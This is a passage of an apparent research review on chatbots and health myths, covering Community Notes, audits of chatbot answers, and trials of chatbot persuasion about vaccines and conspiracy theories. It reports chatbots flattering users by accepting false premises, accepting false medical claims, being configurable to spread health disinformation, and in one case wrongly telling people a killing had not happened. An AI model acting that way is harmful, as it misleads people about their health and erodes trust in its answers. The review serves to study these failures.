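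Meta-analyses agree that false claims still influence people after a correction, but disagree on how much. Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, pooled 52 samples and found that debunking had a large effect, yet people who had seen both the false claim and its correction remained 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations away from people who had seen neither. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies and found a far smaller lingering influence, a correlation of 0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. We guess that the true size varies with the claim. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, and when the correction came after a delay. All three apply to the myth that vaccines cause autism, which started in a leading medical journal and circulated for 12 years before the journal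 retracted the article.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes is the most thoroughly studied attempt to organise public correction. Volunteers on X write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system does not simply count votes, because a large political faction could then publish whatever it liked. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula, which predicts the rating that user u gives note n:

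r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall average and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The algorithm infers fᵤ, the rater's position on a political or similar divide, from past ratings, and fₙ is the note's position on the same divide. If only one side likes a note, the product fᵤfₙ accounts for most of its good ratings. Good ratings that these positions can't explain raise iₙ, the note's helpfulness score. A note appears under the post only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

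The algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero until enough people have rated it. Laprevotte calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings justify a score of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one whose ratings justify 0.5 needs 36. Of roughly 530,000 notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many never get more ratings because raters move on to newer posts.

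The Community Notes that researchers have checked are very accurate. Laprevotte reports that medical professionals judged 98% of COVID-19 vaccine notes accurate. The figure comes from a research letter in *JAMA*, based on a random sample of the 657 notes on the subject written in the year to December 2023. An infectious disease physician and a virologist worked with the reviewers. Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* gives the exact result as 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partially accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. The sample contained 205 notes, and 7% of them cited sources of low credibility such as blogs or tabloids, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The letter did not measure how many false posts had no note, or whether anybody changed their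 mind.

Speed is a much bigger problem. Laprevotte, citing earlier research, writes that notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened. The timings in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) make that plausible. Half of a post's reposts in the first 36 hours came within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5% of the notes that eventually appeared were visible by then. If reposts tail off at a steady rate, 80% of them happen within about 13 hours. Laprevotte puts the average delay before a note appears at 26 hours, although a few very late notes may raise that average.

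The same 2024 study estimates that once a note appears, it cuts further reposts by 62% on average. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) also found fewer views, likes and replies, with larger reductions for notes in simpler language. But if 80% of the reposts have already happened, a 62% cut in the remainder prevents only about 12% of the total. Laprevotte also cites a finding that no note ever appears on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one. If the same timing held and all posts with proposed notes were equally popular, Community Notes would prevent only about 1% of their reposts.

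This would explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no clear reduction when the system expanded worldwide. Engagement with misleading posts fell, but engagement with accurate posts fell in parallel. Selecting notes faster may not help much on its own. Laprevotte tested an alternative selection rule on about 857,000 past notes and found that it would have published 35,945 notes that X did not, but would have published the notes selected by both systems a median of only 0.9 hours earlier. Since July 2025, outside users have been able to run language models that write notes for people to rate, so Community Notes is no longer an example of correction without AI.

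### Rumours that fade and myths that don't

Many health rumours fade whether or not anyone corrects them. The Zika rumour about vaccines and microcephaly receded soon after its April peak, and Ghenai and Mejova detected no response from authoritative sources at that point. In August 2014, some people claimed that drinking or bathing in salt water protected against Ebola. *Social Media's Initial Reaction to Information and Misinformation on Ebola, August 2014* (Fung, Fu and colleagues, 2016) compared tweets from two days, a week apart, and found that the word "salt" was about 90% less common in tweets about Ebola on the later day. But mentions of Nano Silver, another supposed treatment, rose tenfold over the same week. Even a brief rumour can do serious damage, as Ghenai and Mejova note that the salt water claim led to several deaths.

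Self-correction may not explain these declines. People may stop posting about a rumour because they have lost interest in the disease. They may also still believe it after they stop posting, which a count of tweets would not show.

The autism myth has lasted for more than a quarter of a century, and polls show its prevalence holding fairly steady. New parents face the same decision about vaccines every year, so the myth doesn't depend on a single outbreak or news story. It can also produce new rumours. Ghenai and Mejova observed that advocacy websites adapt to each new topic while keeping their core message, so the microcephaly rumour may have faded while the distrust of vaccines behind it remained. The studies of self-correction follow rumours for only days or months, so they provide little evidence about whether public argument weakens a myth over decades.

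A chatbot may have little reliable material to draw on when a rumour is new. There is plenty of evidence against old myths, but a parent who has a doubt when a myth isn't being widely discussed won't find many new refutations on social media. A chatbot can give that parent an answer at once.

### Questions that leave no public trace

According to the displacement argument, private chatbot conversations could make a population worse at correcting health rumours even if chatbots answer every question well, because bystanders don't see the answers as they would if people asked in public.

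Bystanders learn from corrections aimed at other people. In *See Something, Say Something*, Bode and Vraga (2018) showed participants a simulated Facebook feed containing a false claim that genetically modified mosquitoes had caused the Zika outbreak. Participants who also saw corrective stories believed the claim less. Corrections from other users worked about as well as those from an algorithm, including among people prone to conspiracy beliefs.

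Evidence also suggests that chatbots lead people to ask fewer questions in public, at least about programming. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but not in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that social ties kept people posting on Reddit.

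Health forums probably fall between the two. A parent who only wants to know whether the measles vaccine causes autism can easily ask a chatbot instead, like a programmer with an error message. A parent who wants to hear from others raising an autistic child has good reasons to keep posting. If that pattern holds, forums would lose many plain factual questions and keep the conversations between committed members. This could leave fewer undecided people in the threads where myths come up.

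Even without chatbots, most people may never see public corrections of health rumours. In the COVID-19 data, 71% to 80% of tweets received no retweets. In *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, a French doctoral thesis on Twitter and Facebook, Berriche (2024) found that users do voice disagreement and correct each other, but that this mostly produces "dialogues of the deaf" among a small, very active minority. Corrections on forums may reach more people than those on social media, because search engines can bring readers to a good forum answer for years.

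When people ask a chatbot instead of posting their doubts publicly, bystanders also see less of the myth itself. Suppose 100 people would each have posted a doubt that 50 others read, and half of the posts would have drawn a good rebuttal. If all 100 ask a chatbot instead, bystanders lose 2,500 readings of a doubt with a rebuttal, but they also avoid 2,500 readings of a doubt with no answer. For a new rumour, this could do more good than harm, because many of those readers would have been hearing the claim for the first time. The effect looks worse for the autism myth, because two-thirds of US adults have already heard it. They would learn little from another unanswered post, but a rebuttal might still change some minds.

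Chatbots could also lead to more public corrections. Two-thirds of the refutations that Micallef and colleagues collected from ordinary users contained no link to evidence, and those without links tended to be angrier and more abusive. Someone who wants to answer a false post can now ask a chatbot for sources and a calmer draft. Some chatbot answers are also public, and researchers can compare Grok's replies on X with Community Notes on the same posts.

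## Audits of what chatbots say about health myths

In an audit, chatbots are asked a fixed set of questions, and people or software grade the answers. The share of answers graded wrong or otherwise unsatisfactory in published audits ranges from under a tenth to about half. Much of this variation comes from the choice of myths, the wording of the questions and what the graders counted as an error.

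### Five chatbots, 250 answers

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) 50 questions, ten each on vaccines, cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The results appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts rated the answers and found 49.6% of them problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). According to the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, an answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The experts also considered whether answers were complete and whether they gave scientific and unscientific claims equal weight.

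The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, with standardised scores of −2.57 and −2.12 (lower is better). They scored +1.25 on stem cells, +3.74 on athletic performance and +4.35 on nutrition. Open-ended questions, which typically called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, while closed questions, which often had a single correct answer, produced the other nine. A parent who asks a closed question such as "Does the measles vaccine cause autism?" is therefore probably safer than one who asks for a list of natural ways to prevent measles.

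BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, but that would leave only 20 such answers for the other four chatbots combined. Since the five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, the 29 probably includes answers that were only somewhat problematic.

Tiller's team designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that contradicts medical standards, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers acknowledge that this may have exaggerated how common problematic answers are. The 49.6% is therefore the rate of problematic answers to difficult questions in early 2025, and ordinary users probably got a lower share of bad answers even then.

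### False claims in hospital notes and on Reddit

In a February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims and recorded whether the models accepted them. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the claims came from three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short scenarios written by physicians.

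Overall, the models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with neutral wording, the rate was 46.1% for hospital notes but only 8.9% for Reddit myths. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while some models, including the small Gemma-3-4b-it, accepted more than 60%. Models trained specifically for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

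The Reddit figure is the most relevant to health myths. One of the invented recommendations told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which is dangerous advice but not a myth, because nobody was spreading it. This difference also makes it hard to interpret the gap between 8.9% for the Reddit myths and 46.1% for the hospital notes. Omar and colleagues attribute the gap to the authoritative style of the notes. But the models' training data probably contained many refutations of the Reddit myths, and nobody had ever refuted the invented claims.

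Another part of the study does isolate the effect of wording. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the team presented each claim once in neutral form and ten times with a different logical fallacy each time. Adding that many people supported the claim made the models almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept it on average, while adding that a senior clinician had confirmed it made them more likely to accept it. A parent who tells a chatbot that "everyone in my group says" vaccines cause autism may therefore get a more sceptical answer than one who writes "my doctor says".

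### Questions that take the myth for granted

People who already believe a myth often ask questions that assume it is true, such as how soon after the MMR shot they should look for signs of autism. A chatbot that simply answers such a question accepts its false premise. Researchers call the tendency of language models to agree with their users sycophancy.

Early results were poor. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 585 cancer questions that contained a false premise. No model corrected the premise more than 30% of the time. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gave five models illogical requests that treated equivalent drugs as different. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Better instructions and further training brought rejection close to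 100%, so the weakness seems fixable, at least for this narrow kind of error.

More recent models address false assumptions far more often, but they still tend to give the help requested. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum, each containing an assumption that a verified clinician had corrected, and put 100 of them to five models. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88% of cases, but in 73% it also gave the help that the patient had mistakenly asked for. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%.

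In one example, a woman with diabetes asks how to remove a splinter from her red, injured toe. GPT-5 warned her not to do it herself if the toe was red, then gave her steps for approaching it safely. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption. In three of them, the correction made up 5% or less of the text. Even when the researchers gave the models a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 went along with them in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%.

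These rates don't show how often chatbots endorse health myths. Most of the false assumptions concerned the patient's own condition, and an answer could count as going along with an assumption even if it clearly rejected it first. If a chatbot tells a parent that vaccines don't cause autism and then lists the early signs of autism, the parent has still been given a correction. But a worried parent may skim past that one sentence to reach a page of practical advice.

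### Have newer models improved?

Nobody appears to have put Tiller's questions to models released in 2026, so we can't say directly how much error rates have fallen. The rise from at most 30% in *Cancer-Myth* to 78–88% in *MedRedFlag* suggests real progress in correcting false premises. Some of the rise must come from differences between the tests, because *Cancer-Myth* was deliberately adversarial, while Sambara and colleagues gave credit for correcting any one of several assumptions. Yesil (2026), in *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*, reports that consumer chatbots answer basic health questions inaccurately nearly 24% of the time. That is about half of Tiller's figure, but the questions were easier.

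One recent audit covers AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries above its search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a test set from OpenAI in which physicians wrote grading criteria for each question. Another language model, GPT-4.1, applied the criteria. The share of errors in this one audit depends heavily on how we count them:

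| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy points that the overviews failed to earn | 46% |
| Overviews that made a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, where physicians had listed one to avoid | 22% |
| Overviews that failed a general check for factual errors, where the criteria included one | 7% |
| Accuracy points lost through false statements, not omissions | About 5% |

Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. An omission can be dangerous, as when an answer about chest pain doesn't mention calling an ambulance, but it rarely leads someone to believe a myth. For the spread of myths, the last three rows therefore matter more than the first. Tiller's 49.6% also mixes incomplete answers with false ones. The 22% applies only to questions where physicians had foreseen a particular mistake.

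Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews scored slightly higher on accuracy than the models in the original HealthBench tests, which were about two years older. They scored lower than the best of those models on completeness, probably because the overviews are short. But HealthBench covers general medical questions, few of which concern myths.

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes a small test in which staff at a University of Pennsylvania research centre questioned ChatGPT as a hesitant parent might. ChatGPT said that the best available evidence shows the measles vaccine does not cause autism. When staff asked it to list key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, it offered to separate papers on real side effects from those that other researchers had contradicted or journals had retracted, but listed none. When they asked what to tell a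 doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate, it suggested bringing the child's medical history. It did help them find a paediatric practice that accepts unvaccinated children.

This test covered one chatbot and had no formal grading scheme. Still, its result agrees with Tiller's for vaccines, and a chatbot that resisted this kind of pressure seems unlikely to endorse the myth often when a parent asks about it plainly.

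### Testing the product that people use

Most audits send questions through a developer interface, which lets researchers collect thousands of answers automatically. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, checked whether ChatGPT users see the same answers. They submitted 50 patient questions three times each through both the developer interface and ChatGPT, using GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Answers from the two routes differed systematically in length, formatting and how often they included requests for more information, and some of these differences reversed between the two models.

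The medical content differed much less, but the sources cited by GPT-5.4, the only version tested with web search, differed a great deal. Two answers to the same question shared about 17–18% of their cited web pages when both came through the same route, but only 10.9% when they came through different routes. An audit through the developer interface can therefore probably show whether a model has learned that vaccines don't cause autism, but it is less reliable for predicting which vaccine websites ChatGPT would show a parent. The researchers also started every conversation afresh, whereas a real user may have told ChatGPT weeks earlier that they distrust doctors.

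The company or government that sets up a chatbot also influences its answers. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as answering only from official government sources. Its developers had help from Grok and Google's Gemini, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician and CBS News correspondent Céline Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. It got some right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC, which had rewritten its page on vaccines and autism the previous year. A model that rejects the myth that vaccines cause autism in an ordinary audit could therefore answer differently when its operator restricts it to such sources.

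Any score for America.gov may also go out of date quickly. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it at first contradicted some of Trump's claims, such as that he won the 2020 election, but soon stopped answering certain political questions.

A 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that most of the chatbot models it tested could be deliberately set up to give users health disinformation. We can infer little from this about the answers people get from ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini, but a chatbot built to mislead could spread a myth widely if it attracted many users.

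### The same questions put to search engines and social media

A chatbot with a high error rate can still slow the spread of a myth if it replaces a less accurate source. Few audits test chatbots and the alternatives on the same questions. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) compares them on 150 yes-or-no health questions from a research collection on health misinformation. Results from four search engines answered 50–70% of the questions correctly, compared with about 80% for seven language models, most of which are now several generations old.

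The search engines scored lower than the models mainly because many of the pages they returned gave no clear answer. Among pages that did answer, 80–90% were correct, which is at least as good as the models. In this comparison, a person who switched from Google to a chatbot was more likely to get an answer, but the answers were no more reliable. The effect is similar when a chatbot replaces no other source, because it then adds both correct and false answers.

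Other comparisons of chatbots and search engines had mixed results. Ren and Sun (2026), in *Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions*, found that experts preferred the models' responses. *The Reliability Gap* found that search engines gave better information than chatbots about rosacea, a skin condition. *Evaluating the quality, reliability and readability of digital and artificial intelligence resources* also compared social media as a source of information for parents with cancer. Google's pages scored highest, while AI answers scored about the same as TikTok videos.

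| Study | What it measured | AI | Search engines | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Pichel and colleagues | Correct answers to 150 health questions | About 80% | 50–70% | Not tested |
| Ren and Sun | Expert rating of quality, 45 orthodontic questions | 4.00 | 3.50 | Not tested |
| *Evaluating the quality, reliability and readability…* | Reliability score, information for parents with cancer | 2.77 | 3.74 | YouTube 3.00, TikTok 2.73 |

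Reliability scores depend on features such as citing sources, so a chatbot can score badly without saying anything false. Social media is not notorious for myths about braces or parenting with cancer, so a direct comparison of chatbots and social media on vaccines would be much more informative.

Search engines now give AI answers too. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues submitted. The overviews cited fewer than half of the top five ordinary results, and relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and less on government sites and academic health systems. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the overviews with featured snippets, the short extracts that Google displays at the top of some results pages, in 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared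 on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

### From a score to a population

An audit score is an average over the questions the researchers chose, but people ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 5% of questions about famous myths and 30% of questions about obscure ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would find an error rate of 17.5%. Users would get false answers 7.5% of the time if nine in ten of their questions were about famous myths, and 27.5% of the time if nine in ten were about obscure ones. Tiller's audit gave vaccines and athletic performance equal weight, and nobody outside the companies knows how often users ask about each.

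Real users also word questions in ways that change the answers. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found that adding a short context to the prompt, such as one asking for expert knowledge, could lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 75% or less. Audits also don't measure what readers do with an answer. DeVerna and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure a system before anyone uses it. An answer, whether correct or false, doesn't change how common a myth is if the reader doesn't believe it.

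### Famous myths and neglected ones

The clearest pattern across the audits is that chatbots handle famous myths better than obscure ones. In Tiller's audit, they did well on vaccines and cancer. The models that Fernández-Pichel and colleagues tested did better on the COVID-19 questions than on the other sets. One error was GPT-4's answer that evening primrose oil might help with eczema, which the evidence does not support. Very new claims, which few people have refuted yet, are also a problem. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims then circulating online, some even after it had published a correction. Its examples concerned news, not health.

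How often experts have publicly refuted a claim probably explains the pattern better than how well known the subject is, since nutrition is also well known. Decades of studies and rebuttals of the autism myth appear throughout a model's training corpus, and AI companies have an obvious reason to check their models' answers on such a notorious claim. Many supplement claims, by contrast, have been heavily marketed but tested in few good trials. In *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, McNeil (2026) argues that the evidence on everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, is much weaker, and that AI almost never answers "we don't know". McNeil founded a company that assesses health claims, so he has an interest in this argument, but it is consistent with Tiller's finding that the chatbots were consistently confident and refused only two of 250 questions.

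We can roughly estimate how these rates affect the spread of myths using the earlier worked example, in which 30% of would-be sharers ask a chatbot about a claim with a reproduction number of 1.5. Suppose the chatbot either accepts or rejects the claim, 80% of rejections stop the person from sharing, and each acceptance makes them share 1.5 times as much. If the chatbot accepts the claim 8.9% of the time, as the models did with Reddit myths, the claim's reach falls from 58% of the population to about 30%. If it accepts the claim 46.1% of the time, as with the invented hospital advice, the reach falls only to about 52%. The chatbot would increase the claim's reach if it accepted the claim more than about 62% of the time.

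The 80% figure is invented, and hospital notes are an imperfect substitute for obscure myths. The example also leaves out what people would have consulted instead. A parent who searched the web about the autism myth would usually have found good rebuttals anyway, so the chatbot's accuracy may add little. A parent who searched for a neglected myth might have found only a seller's website, so even a mediocre chatbot could be an improvement, unless it relies on the same website.

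Researchers asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, common questions about autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, three conditions linked to stem cell treatments. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A parent could therefore get a sound answer from a chatbot about vaccines and autism, but be directed to a clinic's marketing when they ask about treatments.

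## Randomised trials of conversations about vaccines and other myths

Randomised trials can test whether conversations with a chatbot change belief in a myth, because chance decides who discusses the myth with the chatbot and who does something else. The idea that such conversations have a lasting effect comes mainly from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The paper reported that talking with GPT-4 Turbo for a few minutes cut belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the reduction was still there two months later.

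### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The treatment group then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had been given their reasons and instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. These conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Both groups then rated the statement again.

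In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and it had not risen again after ten days or two months. In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Across both experiments, conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories had an effect of about 12 points.

The paper's public data contained errors, and in 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the dataset. They reran the analysis and told the journal that the direction, significance and approximate size of the results had not changed. Their corrected dataset of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 748 participants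 in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and its summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results twice, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The basic effect therefore looks real, although much of the later work on conspiracy theories comes from the same research group.

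To find the cause, the same group changed one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate, or roughly halving the length of the answers made no detectable difference. Neither did telling the model to inform people instead of persuading them, which lowered belief by 11.6 points. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though the model still said the theory was false. The experiment could reliably detect only the loss of about half the effect or more, so some of the other changes may have mattered a little.

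The weak result without evidence suggests that a chatbot may convince few people if it rejects a myth in one sentence and moves on, as GPT-5 did in some of the audited answers. However, in the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

Rodrigo's simulations raised the possibility that committed believers ignore any answer far from their own view. These experiments suggest that many do not, at least once they have agreed to talk. Belief still fell by an average of 8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, when the model used evidence. It fell by about 7 points more among believers whose friends and family mostly agreed with them than among similar people in the control group. But most participants still believed the theory afterwards. Of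 those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment, and 23.1% in the second.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on people having special respect for machines. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that an experiment with nearly 1,000 people found the effect whether or not they knew they were talking to an AI. The preprint *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes, in the words of its full title, that chatbots do so "Not Because of but Despite Being Perceived as AI".

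### A chatbot against a leaflet

All of these experiments measured belief, but *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) measured parents' intention to vaccinate a child against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer, and then asked whether they had done it. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in June 2026, included 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. At the start, they put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average.

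One group received no message. Another read leaflet-length text from their own country's health agency, and the text stayed on screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which was told to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. One of these groups used a default chatbot that wrote in the model's usual style, often with paragraphs and bullet points, and the other used a conversational version that wrote at most three sentences at a time.

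| | No message | Leaflet | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents assigned | 324 | 325 | 324 | 324 |
| Gave no answer on intent straight afterwards | 10% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| Immediate effect on intent (d) | – | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Effect on intent at 15 days | – | Yes | None detected | Yes |
| Effect on intent at 45 days | – | Yes (d = 0.17) | None detected | None detected |
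| Effect on reported vaccination | – | None detected | None detected | None detected |

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. A d of 0.53 means the leaflet group's average intent was about half a standard deviation above that of the group with no message. The standard deviation differs between trials, so comparing them by d can mislead. The 12.3-point effect in the second conspiracy experiment of 2024 corresponds to a d of 0.79, because everyone had started in the upper half of the scale and their scores were close together. In the HPV trial, where scores varied much more, a d of 0.53 corresponds to roughly 13 points at most, so the two effects are about the same size in points.

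Uneven dropout may have undone some of the benefit of randomisation in this trial. Its preprint, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), reports that 72 parents in the two chatbot groups began the session but never gave the final rating, compared with nine in the leaflet group. If parents who disliked the chatbot's arguments left early, the results from those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was. Sehgal and colleagues kept all 1,297 parents in the analysis and estimated the missing answers from all the other data they had on each parent. This works only if the parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed. Those who left had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines, so any remaining error probably favours the chatbots.

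Without the leaflet group, the trial would have looked like a success for AI. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," senior author Sharath Chandra Guntuku said in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. The leaflet had an advantage it lacks in ordinary life, because the researchers paid parents to read it and 98% of those who answered said they had read it carefully. The trial therefore shows that a leaflet is about as persuasive as a chatbot once somebody reads it, but not which of the two a doubtful parent is more likely to look at.

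The trial found no effect on vaccination, but it could have missed a modest increase. It recruited somewhat fewer people than planned, and by day 45 only 82 parents across the four groups had reported a vaccination.

A larger trial reached a similar result on intent. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* assigned 7,368 Americans to a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a CDC brochure, or a chat about something else. Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The differences between the conversation and the brochure were not statistically significant. The conversation produced more increases of over 30 points, but the researchers looked for these only after seeing the data. An automated check of 15,559 claims by the model rated 0.4% as medically inaccurate.

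Sehgal and colleagues also discuss a US report that a chatbot based on GPT-4 outperformed a CDC brochure. Parents in that study spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and they gave their final answers in the same session.

AI-written text can sometimes persuade people more than human-written text, even without a conversation. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a trial with 915 adults, both a chatbot and a single AI-written message raised willingness to take a stool test by about 13 points, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. Neither beat the experts' material for colonoscopy, a much less pleasant test. The chatbot did no better than the single message, although people spent three minutes longer on it. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist"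 chatbot and reflection tasks*, mention an earlier chatbot about genetically modified food that also did no better than a list of the same arguments. On health subjects, the content of the answer seems to matter more than the conversation.

### More bookings in China

The best evidence that a chatbot can change behaviour comes from Shanghai and Anhui Province. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes and included 2,671 parents in the final analysis. In half of the classes, parents of girls had access to a purpose-built vaccine chatbot for two weeks. Parents in the other classes received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

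By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccine for their daughters, against 1.8% in the control group. Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received a dose, or about one extra vaccination for every 80 parents offered the chatbot. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 18% in the control group.

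Nearly three-quarters of parents were already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot probably helped some of them to act. Many of the parents' questions concerned eligibility, cost and where to get an appointment. The chatbot didn't make reluctant parents willing, as the share willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. It also had no clear effect on confidence in the vaccine. Parents with the chatbot did get slightly better at spotting false rumours about HPV, going from 2.5 to 2.7 on a four-point test while the control group stayed at 2.4.

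This may explain why the results differ from those of Sehgal's trial, in which the parents were mostly unwilling and had only one short conversation. The chatbot also had an easier comparison, because the Chinese control group got no leaflet, so we can't tell whether two weeks of good written information would have worked as well. Two other Chinese trials increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that those trials used rule-based or hybrid chatbots built into health services, which are not very comparable to ChatGPT.

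### Conspiracy theories about last week's news

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reported two experiments on beliefs about recent attacks. One began three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views of it. The other took place about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of the killing. Participants talked to a Gemini model about their theory, read a list of 15 checked facts, or discussed cats and dogs with the model.

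The conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the chat about pets. These effects are roughly half as large as those for older theories. When little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution until better evidence emerged. It also wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

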